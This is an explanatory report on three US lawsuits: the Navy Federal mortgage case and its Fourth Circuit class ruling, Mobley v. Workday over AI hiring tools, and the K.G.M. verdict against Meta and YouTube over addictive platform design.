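Navy Federal, the largest credit union in the United States, serves members of the military and their families. On December 14, 2023, CNN reported that it had the widest racial gap in approval rates among the country's 50 largest mortgage lenders. Two members sued three days later, according to CU Times' *Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Navy's Alleged Racial Disparity in Mortgages* (2023). Neither had appeared in CNN's report.

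CNN's figures for conventional mortgages, the kind without government backing, were as follows:

| Applicants | Navy Federal's approval rate | Ratio to the white rate |
|---|---|---|
| White | 77% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 69% | 0.90 |
| Hispanic | 56% | 0.73 |
| Black | 48% | 0.62 |

The ratio for Black applicants is far below four-fifths, but that rule of thumb comes from employment law and does not decide a lending case. Navy Federal denies discriminating. In its *Application for first extension of time to file cert petition* (2026), it describes itself as the nation's leading lender to Black borrowers, and the African American Credit Union Coalition supported it on appeal.

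The court combined several suits into one with nine plaintiffs. The plaintiffs alleged that Navy Federal collected the same form from every applicant and ran the answers through a secret underwriting algorithm, and that some of the information could act as a proxy for race. They wanted to represent every minority applicant since 2018 whom the credit union had denied, or had charged more or kept waiting longer than similar white applicants.

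In May 2024, Judge Leonie Brinkema dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue. She refused to let the plaintiffs represent anyone else, and at a hearing compared the applicants to "apples, oranges, grapefruits and bananas". Discovery had not begun, so she had no evidence about the algorithm.

The US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit partly reversed her, 2–1, on February 9, 2026. Judge Toby Heytens, joined by Judge Norman Moon, held that a judge may reject a class before discovery only if the complaint itself shows that the class fails as a matter of law. The majority treated the two proposed kinds of class differently.

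A class seeking damages must show that common questions outweigh individual ones and that a class action is the best way to handle the dispute. The nine plaintiffs lived in five states, applied for at least four loan products and received different results. The judges agreed with Brinkema that a damages class for everyone like them could not work.

A class that seeks injunctive relief does not have to meet those two tests. It still needs commonality, and the majority found it was enough to allege that Navy Federal used one algorithm for everyone. Discovery could show, for the whole group, whether Navy Federal used a single algorithm, whether the algorithm caused the racial gap and, if so, whether the credit union had a good enough reason to use it.

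Judge Julius Richardson would have rejected both classes. He thought the complaint included almost nothing about how the algorithm worked or how it interacted with loan officers, who also had discretion. He noted that Navy Federal approved 48% of Black applicants for conventional mortgages but 72% for mortgages backed by the Department of Veterans Affairs, which he took as a strong sign that it used different processes for the two. He also asked what single practice could cause one person's denial and another person's delay.

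The point about delays is persuasive, because an underwriting formula may have nothing to do with how long an application waits. The plaintiffs would have had a stronger case with a narrower class. The difference between loan products is weaker evidence. A government guarantee reduces the lender's risk, so one algorithm could easily approve more of the guaranteed loans. A better test would compare approval rates for Black and white applicants for the same product after accounting for credit risk, but the plaintiffs cannot run that test without the lender's data.

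The Fourth Circuit's decision did not revive the part of the case that threatened Navy Federal with large damages, although ABA Banking Journal's *Fourth Circuit revives class action challenging Navy Federal’s mortgage lending practices* (2026) describes it as a revival of the case. Suppose a rejected applicant gets a $300,000 loan elsewhere, at 7% instead of 6.5%. The extra interest over 30 years is about $36,000, which is a lot for a family but probably less than it would cost to hire experts and fight for access to a secret algorithm. The housing and lending statutes let winning plaintiffs recover legal fees, but few applicants are likely to sue alone.

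An injunction could matter more than the money because it could require Navy Federal to change its algorithm for every future applicant, as SafeRent agreed to do for voucher holders. But Richardson pointed out that class members generally cannot opt out, so if nine plaintiffs argue the case badly, everyone else is bound by the result.

The Fourth Circuit sent the case back for discovery, as CU Times' *Virginia's Fourth Circuit Judges Split Ruling in Navy Federal's Discrimination Case* (2026) explains. Navy Federal then planned to ask the Supreme Court to decide whether the complaint was detailed enough to justify class discovery. The Chief Justice gave it until June 9, 2026, to file, according to the docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Navy Federal Credit Union, Applicant v. Laquita Oliver, et al* (2026). It is unclear whether Navy Federal did so. SMU's *Petitions and applications docketed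 on June 12, 2026* (2026) lists no petition from Navy Federal, but it covers only that day.

If the case reaches class certification, the Wells Fargo order is a good guide to what Navy Federal will argue. The Fourth Circuit gave the Navy Federal plaintiffs a chance to look for a common cause of the racial gap they allege. The Wells Fargo plaintiffs had already had that chance when Judge Donato ruled, and they showed a racial gap without explaining what caused it.

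### The reporting rule behind the lending suits

CNN could compare lenders because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires large mortgage lenders to give the government data on their applications, including the applicant's race and the outcome. The government publishes an anonymized version. A newsroom could use these public records to calculate Navy Federal's approval rates, which no applicant could have calculated from a rejection letter.

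The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. Navy Federal Credit Union* shows that one of the early complaints attached CNN's article as an exhibit. According to Richardson, the combined complaint's evidence of disparate impact came almost entirely from CNN's analysis and a report by the National Credit Union Administration, the federal regulator. Brinkema found the racial gaps sufficient to let the disparate impact claims proceed. So most of the evidence for this private suit came from a reporting rule that does not itself forbid any lending practice.

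In March 2022, Bloomberg News used the same kind of federal data to show that Wells Fargo had approved 47% of Black homeowners' refinancing applications in 2020, compared with 72% of white homeowners'. At least one suit against the bank had been filed a few weeks earlier. More followed, and the court combined them. The disclosure data may well have encouraged those later suits, but it did not start the litigation.

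The public data also leaves out credit scores, and CNN warned that it could not account for them, for applicants' cash deposits or for their history with the lender. The regulator's economists, who had fuller data on the whole credit union industry, estimated that minority applicants were 1.2 to 1.9 times as likely as white applicants to be denied. They cautioned that this was not evidence of discrimination, because their data still lacked important credit-risk factors.

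The median credit scores from the SafeRent case show how much this omission could matter. With a cutoff of 700, the median white consumer would pass and the median Black consumer would not, even if the lender never looked at race. A mortgage lender can defend such a cutoff by showing that credit scores predict default. That defense was weaker for SafeRent when it scored voucher holders, because the voucher covered most of their rent. The same gap in credit scores may therefore help a lender explain its results and help a renter challenge a screening score.

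Disclosure is also valuable because people have a limited time to sue. A federal appeals panel let borrowers sue the mortgage lender Emigrant after the deadline because they could not reasonably have discovered a pattern of discrimination from their own loans (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Emigrant asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. Courts do not always extend the deadline, and a person who learns of a pattern ten years later may have lost the documents needed to prove a claim.

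No comparable federal database covers rental applications. The SafeRent plaintiffs had to argue from national differences in credit scores, SafeRent's failure to account for housing vouchers, and what they knew of individual rejections. A rule requiring screening companies to report results by race would make it easier to find those with the largest gaps. The lending cases suggest that the rule should also cover the main inputs to the decision, because plaintiffs can sue on approval rates alone but are unlikely to win.

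### The federal government retreats from disparate impact

In January 2023, the Justice Department and the Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a statement of interest in the renters' lawsuit against SafeRent. Federal policy has since moved in the opposite direction.

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. In it, he told agencies to give such cases low priority and to review pending ones, including those under the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. He also told the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that recognize disparate impact.

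The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then changed Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The old regulation recognized that a lender could violate the Act through a neutral policy with discriminatory effects. In November 2025 the bureau proposed removing that principle, on the view that Congress had never authorized it, and it has since adopted the change. Opponents are trying to overturn the change in court, and by the end of October 2026 one of the country's oldest civil rights groups had brought a second suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

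Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims, at least in housing. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them, and neither a president nor an agency can overrule that decision. The Act covers mortgages as well as rentals, so all three suits could still rely on it. Massachusetts renters also have state law, which would still support the income-based SafeRent class.

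Plaintiffs have a weaker position on car loans, credit cards and business loans. The Fair Housing Act generally does not apply to them, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate impact claims. Lower courts have accepted such claims for decades, and Wells Fargo did not contest the point before Donato, but another lender now might. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so the bureau's new view does not bind them, but plaintiffs can no longer cite a federal regulation that supports their claims.

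The larger loss is in public enforcement. A federal agency can examine a lender's files, including the credit scores missing from the public data, and it does not need a judge to certify a class first. Private plaintiffs have to find a pattern without those files, survive a motion to dismiss, and then trace it to a policy that affected everyone they want to represent. The executive order left the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act in place, so reporters and lawyers can still find gaps like the one at Navy Federal. But the agencies best placed to explain those gaps now have orders to give such cases low priority.

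## Hiring software: Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is a federal discrimination suit in San Francisco over software that helps employers sort job applications. Derek Mobley filed it in February 2023 and alleges that Workday's tools screen out applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. No court has found that the software discriminates. After almost four years, the two sides are still arguing over who may sue together.

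Job applicants start with less information than the borrowers who sued Wells Fargo and Navy Federal. No public record like the mortgage data shows whom employers turn down, so Mobley had to build his case from his own rejections.

### A hundred applications and no offer

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarizes his allegation that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday and was rejected every time. He alleges that one of the jobs was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already working as a contractor in a role with much the same requirements.

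The timing of Mobley's rejections suggested that no person had read his applications. He applied to a company called Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected by 1:50 a.m. Other rejections also arrived outside business hours.

The employers were in different industries, but they all used Workday. When Mobley found a job on a site such as LinkedIn, the link took him to a Workday page where he had to create an account, so he knew which company's software was handling his applications. Someone whose résumé passes through a less visible system may never learn which company's software handled it.

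Suing Workday also let Mobley use all his rejections together as evidence. Against any single employer he would have had one rejection, which is almost no evidence of how a group fares. Judge Rita Lin compared his record to 100 qualified applicants like him all being rejected by the same company. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so nobody had yet tested his allegations.

A long run of rejections is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, when employers made about 27 million offers on 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software. That is one offer for every 13 applications. If each application had that chance independently, about one person in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row. So many people use the software that quite a few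 honest, qualified applicants could have a record like Mobley's without any bias. A rejection at 1:50 a.m. doesn't show that AI was responsible either, since a simple rule written by the employer, such as a required license, works just as fast.

### An agent, though not an employment agency

Federal job discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 because it gave too little detail about Workday's role. But she let Mobley try again with other theories, including that Workday was its customers' agent, as Law and the Workplace (2024) explains.

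In July 2024, she rejected the employment agency theory for good. An employment agency "procures" workers, meaning it finds them for an employer. Mobley had found the jobs himself, and Workday became involved only after he decided to apply.

Lin allowed the agent theory to proceed. The three statutes at issue, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act, each define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether software or a person then does the work.

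She used the example of a spreadsheet to show where this liability stops. If an employer uses one to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not liable, because the employer made the choice. Workday's software allegedly did more by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

Lin also worried about a gap in the law. She asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that secretly designs a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. An employer that didn't know would not be liable for intentional discrimination, and without the agent theory the vendor apparently wouldn't be either. This is a good argument for applying the agent theory to intentional discrimination claims, but Lin dismissed Mobley's because he had no facts to show that Workday meant to discriminate. Mobley can ask to restore them if discovery produces such facts.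 His surviving claims are for disparate impact, for which an employer can be liable without knowing how its software works. For those claims, the advantage of suing the vendor is mostly practical, as it was for the renters who sued SafeRent.

No appeals court has yet reviewed the agency theory in this case. One objection to it is that an agent must be under its principal's control, and an employer cannot even inspect a vendor's proprietary rules. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) replies that the right to control is enough, and that employers keep this right because they can turn off features, override results or end the contract. If that is correct, Workday's claim that its customers are in charge helps Mobley show that Workday is their agent. But if the evidence shows that customers made all the real choices, Workday starts to look like a company that makes spreadsheet software, which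 is not an agent of the employers who use it.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these statutes, filed a brief supporting Mobley. The agency withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, a few months before the president told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Even before that order, the EEOC had never brought its own suit over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). That leaves private plaintiffs to do much of the testing of these tools in court.

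### One recommendation system as a "unified policy"

In a preliminary ruling in May 2025, Lin let Mobley's age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action. At this stage, plaintiffs need only make substantial allegations that they are "similarly situated", and the only consequence is that other eligible people receive notice of the suit. The law firm DWT (2025) describes the bar as low and notes that employers typically ask the court to break up the collective after discovery, when the judge examines the evidence more closely.

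Workday argued that the applicants had too little in common, because employers choose whether to turn on its AI features and only some applicants were qualified for the jobs they sought. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin answered that Mobley was challenging one "unified policy", the use of Workday's AI recommendation system. Evidence about the whole group can show whether that system puts people over 40 at a disadvantage, even if the effect varies from one employer to another.

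Her reasoning depends on defining the injury as having to compete on unequal terms, rather than losing a particular job. An applicant who would never have been hired can therefore still ask for an injunction, although qualifications may matter for damages.

The collective covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, but only if three things happened:

1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
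2. The result was something less than a recommendation to hire.
3. Workday passed that result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

An applicant who failed only the employer's own criteria is not a member of the collective. Lin left the parties to work out what counts as a recommendation, since one of the tools rates applicants "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and it is not obvious which of these ratings qualify. In July 2025, she extended the collective to applicants processed by features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought the year before.

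Three months after the May ruling, another judge on the same court refused to certify the Wells Fargo classes. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because Lin had not yet asked Mobley for proof of causation, which the Wells Fargo applicants still lacked after discovery.

### Can job applicants bring the age claim at all?

Workday's broadest legal argument is that the age discrimination act does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have read the act the same way. They concluded that the relevant clause, which refers to a person's "status as an employee", protects only people who already have the job.

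Lin rejected the argument on March 6, 2026 (HR Dive, 2026). Workday had pointed out that Congress tried and failed to amend the act to cover applicants, but Lin noted that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments. She relied on a 2017 decision from her own court that allowed applicants to bring such claims. Workday said that decision was no longer valid because courts must now interpret statutes without deferring to agencies. Lin replied that the decision had never depended on deference, and that she could still find the EEOC's longstanding view persuasive.

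The ruling lets applicants in Chicago and Miami, where the contrary decisions apply, join the nationwide collective in San Francisco even though they could not bring this claim in a local federal court. Workday asked on March 27 for permission to appeal early. If the Ninth Circuit eventually sides with the other two appeals courts, the federal age claim will fail for everyone who joined. The race and disability claims would survive, as would a sex discrimination claim added in 2026. Lin has also let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

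### Workday's account of its tools

Workday denies that its software makes hiring decisions. It describes the disputed tools this way:

| Tool | What Workday says it does |
|---|---|
| Candidate Skills Match | Compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match |
| Spotlight | Measures how well an application fits the job's requirements |
| Fetch | Shows recruiters people who applied in the past |
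| Workday Assessment Connector | Gives employers access to other companies' AI features |

In filings on November 10, 2026, Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday says that two companies built the first three tools with different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. More than 11,500 organizations use its software.

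If the tools really work so differently, the claim of a unified policy is seriously weakened, although Skills Match alone could still count as one for the people it scored. Workday's denials are also harder to accept because its own website advertised "job recommendations" and said the software could cut hiring time by "automatically dispositioning" candidates.

Workday also told HR Dive that it does not train its AI recruiting tools to use or identify race, age or disability. That would be a strong answer to a claim of intentional discrimination, but it does not resolve a disparate impact claim. Mobley's résumé said he graduated from Morehouse in 1995, and software could pick up on the college or the year without receiving his race or age.

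### Fifteen thousand out of how many?

Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period, and that notice could go to "hundreds of millions" of potential plaintiffs. The collective cannot be that large, because fewer than 200 million Americans are 40 or older. Lin called the figure a rough estimate that ignored the limits in her definition of the collective. DWT thought the collective could include millions of people.

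Even that would make 15,000 a tiny share. If one million people were eligible, 1.5% joined. If ten million were, 0.15% did.

To join this collective, each person had to submit a consent form by March 7, 2026, according to a notice from the plaintiffs' lawyers published by KCCR. A class action for damages would have included everyone eligible who did not opt out. Rejected applicants may ignore such a notice because they usually aren't told whether software scored their applications, and someone who assumes a recruiter chose a better candidate has no reason to think there is anything to sue over.

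The same ignorance weakens the position of people who did join. The notice invited anyone who had applied through Workday and was at least 40 at the time, because applicants know those facts about themselves. But membership also depends on whether the AI scored them, which they can't know. Workday now argues that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that the AI scored them, and it wants Lin to break up the collective. Each person would then have to sue alone over a job they might not have got anyway.

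A low opt-in rate can remove most of the financial pressure to test a product. Suppose biased scores cost a million people $1,000 each in lost job opportunities. The harm is $1 billion, but if only 15,000 of them join and win, the company pays $15 million. An injunction, as in the Navy Federal case, could still help people who never joined.

To try to get around the problem, the plaintiffs asked Lin in September 2026 to certify nationwide class actions over race, sex, age and disability discrimination, which Workday says would "sweep in millions of applicants". On March 9, 2027, she will hear that request and Workday's motion to break up the age collective. A separate suit addresses the lack of awareness more directly by accusing Eightfold AI, another hiring software company, of compiling reports on applicants without their knowledge or consent. If applicants had to be told about such reports,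 as tenants are when a screening report leads a landlord to reject them, many more would know that they might have a claim.

### The evidence is with the employers

Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data from discovery contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. If so, the age claim lacks important evidence. In May 2025, Lin had expected the data to be fairly easy to get. Workday's contracts let it open customers' files under a court order, and a graduation year can stand in for an age. But the court later refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, according to Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*. The data belongs to the employers and is stored in password-protected accounts that Workday is not free to enter.

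Suing the vendor allowed Mobley to connect 100 separate rejections, but the records that could explain them belong to companies he did not sue. His lawyers can subpoena employers, though subpoenaing hundreds of them would be slow and expensive. In January 2026, a judge had already accused the lawyers of unreasonable delays. They disputed this and said the AARP Foundation might join them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026).

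Workday makes its own comparison using the plaintiffs' declarations, which report rejection or silence both from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This shows that people get rejected without the AI, but it is weak evidence of whether the AI makes rejection more likely for older people, because those who join a suit over rejections will mostly report rejections. A better comparison would include all applicants. If older people got interviews 90% as often as younger ones at employers with the features off, but only 60% as often at similar employers with them on, the software would be a likely cause.

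An expert with access to the software could also test it without employer records, by submitting pairs of résumés that differ only in the graduation year and seeing whether the scores change. This test would miss subtler effects, such as a preference for skills that younger people list more often, and it would not show how many people lost work. But it would produce evidence about Workday's own tool. Mobley's complaint instead cites general research on biased algorithms and a hiring algorithm that Amazon abandoned, which had disadvantaged women. These examples show that such software can discriminate, but they don't establish that Workday's does.

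Lawyers are already telling employers to respond to the case. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises them to ask vendors how they test for bias and to get contractual assurances about discrimination. Strydom suggests keeping a record of which AI features an employer turned on and why. Employers who follow this advice may catch some biased tools, but the advice is not evidence that any have. Several states have also passed laws on automated hiring since the suit began, so even a documented change would be hard to credit to Mobley alone.

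Lin's spreadsheet example may also encourage vendors to reduce their own risk by giving customers more settings and describing every result as the employer's decision. Applicants would then have to sue employers one at a time again, even if most of those employers had kept the default settings.

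## Social media: K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

*K.G.M. v. Meta* is a personal injury suit in Los Angeles over the design of Meta's Instagram and Google's YouTube. In March 2026, a jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said the two platforms had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. Hers was the first of thousands of similar suits to go to trial. Both companies have appealed.

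K.G.M., whom the court identified only by her initials, could not point to a single moment of harm, as Derek Mobley could to the minute an employer turned him down. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and joined TikTok's predecessor and Snapchat soon afterwards. Over the following years she harmed herself and suffered from anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. Many teenagers develop these problems for other reasons, and Meta blamed her home life.

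### Fourteen years from first use to verdict

K.G.M. sued in July 2023, when she was 17. The verdict came about 14 years after she first used YouTube, but the lawsuit took less than three years. For most of the time before it, her family saw no grounds to sue. Her mother learned of the dangers from an episode of *60 Minutes*, long after K.G.M. had started using the apps, according to the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025). California generally pauses the deadline for suing until a child turns 18. Without that pause, much of the claim might have expired before she sued.

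Delay makes an injury cheaper for the company that causes it. If a company earns 7% a year on its money, $4.2 million due in 14 years costs it about $1.6 million today. The managers who chose the design may also have left by then.

### How the plaintiffs got around Section 230

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, a website is generally not liable for what its users post. If a girl develops an eating disorder after watching hundreds of dieting videos on Instagram, her parents can sue the people who made the videos, but they can't hold Instagram liable as the publisher.

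The plaintiffs therefore challenged features that the companies had built themselves. Autoplay starts the next video before the viewer has decided to watch it. Endless scrolling removes the bottom of the page, where a user might stop. Recommendation software predicts what will keep each user watching and shows more of it.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California state cases, first accepted this approach in October 2023. She wrote that the features allegedly harmed minors "regardless of the particular third-party content viewed", according to MediaPost's *Teens Can Sue Platforms Over Social Media Addiction, Judge Rules*. Meta tried again shortly before trial, arguing that endless scrolling had merely led K.G.M. to content. Kuhl replied in November 2025 that a company is not immune just because the injury would not have happened without somebody's posts. K.G.M. had testified that endless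 scrolling on Instagram and autoplay on YouTube harmed her, and Kuhl left the jury to decide whether they had. She also rejected a free speech defense, because she did not think endless scrolling resembled an editor's choice of what to publish.

The federal judge in charge of similar cases, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, allowed a different set of claims, so the same feature could support a claim in Los Angeles but not in Oakland. She held that Section 230 barred claims over recommendation algorithms but not claims that the platforms had failed to warn users about addiction, according to MediaPost's *Meta, YouTube And Other Platforms Must Face Lawsuit Over Harm To Teens*. In a suit by state attorneys general, she ruled out challenges to endless scrolling and to the display of likes but allowed one to filters that alter a person's appearance, as Bloomberg Government's *Meta Can’t Escape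 States’ Claims It Hooked Kids on Platforms* reports.

Some critics think no such line exists. Goldman (2026) argues in *Comments on the Jury Verdict* that a platform's configuration is an editorial decision about how to present other people's posts. Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, asks readers to imagine Instagram with the same scrolling and autoplay but only videos of paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted to it and concludes that the content causes the harm.

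The thought experiment shows that the features need interesting content to work, but not that they add nothing to its effect. A better test would keep the videos and remove the autoplay. If teenagers then found it easier to stop, the feature would have an effect of its own, and a platform can measure this by trying both versions on different groups of users. Recommendations are harder to defend as a matter of pure design, because what the software produces is a selection of posts. (Chatbot companies have a weaker claim to Section 230, since their own systems write the output, though they have raised free speech defenses.)

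### What the jury decided

Jurors answered the same seven questions about each company. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), they were, in slightly simpler words:

1. Was Meta negligent in designing or operating Instagram?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?
3. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that the design or operation was likely to be dangerous when a minor used Instagram in a foreseeable way?
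4. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that users would not realize the danger?
5. Did it fail to warn adequately?
6. Would a reasonable platform company have warned users or told them how to use the platform safely?
7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?

The jury answered yes to all seven questions for both companies. According to K.G.M.'s lawyers, the vote was 10 to 2 on every question. California requires only nine of twelve jurors to agree on a civil verdict. The jury also found by clear and convincing evidence that each company had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, which allowed it to award punitive damages. The punitive amounts in the table come from Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026).

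| | Share of responsibility | Compensatory | Punitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 70% | $2.1m | $2.1m | $4.2m |
| YouTube | 30% | $0.9m | $0.9m | $1.8m |
| Both | 100% | $3m | $3m | $6m |

The jury had to divide 100% between Meta and YouTube, so Meta's 70% does not mean that Instagram caused 70% of K.G.M.'s illness. The form had no line for her family, or for TikTok and Snap, which had settled with her before the trial. The Miami jury in the Tesla case, by contrast, could assign two-thirds of the fault to the driver.

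The verdict forms also don't show which features the jurors blamed, because the first question was about the design or operation of the whole platform. This could matter on appeal. If a higher court decides that Section 230 protects endless scrolling, it will not know whether the jury would have found negligence without that feature. The jury's answers about warnings give K.G.M. a second basis for the award, which fits better with Rogers's view of Section 230.

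Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion (Newsday, 2026), so its share of the award is about 11 minutes of revenue. Under Shavell's rule, doubling the damages would be right for a company that expected to pay in half of such cases. The real chance of paying must be much lower, because families take years to notice the harm and can seldom trace it to one app. If only one injured user in 50 sued and won, damages would have to be 50 times the harm.

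### One cause among several

K.G.M. did not have to prove that the platforms were the only or main cause of her illness. Under California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a factor is substantial if a reasonable person would think it contributed to the harm and its part was more than "remote or trivial." The instruction's optional last sentence adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

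A small contribution can satisfy this test, but the plaintiff still has to show that the contribution is more likely than not. If jurors are 60% sure that Instagram added a tenth to a girl's distress, they should find that it was a substantial factor in that part of her harm. But they should find for Meta if they are only 40% sure that Instagram caused all of her distress.

Courts have dealt with slow injuries before, mainly in asbestos cases. A worker may fall ill decades after exposure to several companies' products, and nobody can tell whose fibers did the damage. California courts therefore use a special instruction for cancers caused by asbestos, and one appeals court warned that jurors could misread "remote" as meaning long ago. But asbestos is by far the main cause of mesothelioma, a rare cancer, so the diagnosis itself is strong evidence of exposure, while a diagnosis of depression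 doesn't identify a cause.

K.G.M.'s lawyers had to make up for this with testimony. K.G.M. and her therapist described her compulsive use, and an expert, Dr. Bagot, testified about which design features can cause the kinds of harm she suffered. The companies had tried to exclude such experts, but Kuhl admitted ten of the eleven proposed, while barring them from discussing the companies' intentions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*. On the failure to warn, K.G.M.'s mother had testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known of the harm. Any parent might sincerely believe that afterwards, so it is fairly weak evidence of what she would have done if warned at the time.

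Meta replied that K.G.M.'s troubles had begun at home and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. PBS's *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reports that YouTube focused on how she used its product and argued that it is not social media. Meta's point about the therapists is weaker because the law does not require a single cause, and because a therapist treating a depressed teenager may have little reason to ask about features such as autoplay.

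Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that the jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. The Tesla jury, which had a recording of the crash, deliberated for less than a day.

### What research shows about the average teenager

Scientists still disagree about whether social media harms young people on average. The jury had to decide whether two products harmed one person, and the answer to either question can be yes when the other is no. For example, if a platform lowered the well-being of 5% of teenagers by a full standard deviation and did nothing to the rest, those teenagers would be badly hurt, but the average effect across all teenagers would be 0.05 standard deviations, which most researchers would call tiny.

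Some of the best evidence of average harm comes from Facebook's early years, when the company opened the site to American colleges in stages. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, compared students at colleges that already had Facebook with students at colleges that did not yet have it. Access worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Because the timing of access did not depend on which students were already unhappy, this is better evidence of causation than a survey. But the students were adults, and Facebook then had no endless feed of recommended videos.

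A *JAMA* study of about 4,300 American children (Xiao et al., 2025) bears more directly on K.G.M.'s claim because it measured compulsive use separately from time spent. Children whose social media use became increasingly compulsive were about twice as likely to report suicidal behavior as those whose compulsive use stayed low. Total screen time did not predict suicidal behavior. These results fit the plaintiffs' theory well, although distress may also make children use their phones compulsively.

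A National Academies committee, however, concluded in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023) that research had not shown that social media changes adolescent health across the whole population. Shortly before the trial, a University of Manchester team reported that, among about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14, those who spent more time on social media than usual did not have more symptoms of anxiety or depression a year later. The study is large and follows the right age group, but it relies on pupils' own estimates of their use and could miss harm to a small minority.

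Experiments have found small effects that either side can cite. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid American adults to stop using one of the platforms for six weeks before the 2020 election. Their emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations without Facebook and 0.04 without Instagram. A six-week study of adults provides little evidence about the effects of ten years of use in childhood, and no ethics board would let researchers assign children to use Instagram for that long.

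This makes the K.G.M. verdict a poor guide to the next case, though it doesn't make the verdict unreasonable. A plaintiff whose problems began before she had a phone might lose under the same jury instructions.

### The cases waiting behind hers

By the spring of 2026, more than 10,000 individuals and almost 800 school districts had sued social media companies. K.G.M.'s case was the first bellwether trial. Multiplying her $6 million by 10,000 gives $60 billion, and Goldman thinks liability on this scale threatens the whole industry. That figure assumes every plaintiff would win and was injured as badly as K.G.M., so it is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of the likely total.

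Later trials could have improved the estimate, but the companies have settled before juries could decide them:

- The next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).
- The second Los Angeles trial was to test the claims of two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B. TikTok and YouTube settled with both in advance. Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. on October 30, two days after jury selection began.
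- Snap, the last defendant, settled on November 2 and ended the trial before it had a jury, as Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports.

A company that can choose which test cases to settle will usually settle the ones it expects to lose, so any verdicts that follow will make the remaining claims look weaker than they are.

The companies have meanwhile challenged the only verdict so far. On June 9, Kuhl denied their motions for a new trial and found "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. regardless of the content she saw, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and YouTube appealed within days. There was no sign of a decision on either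 appeal by early December.

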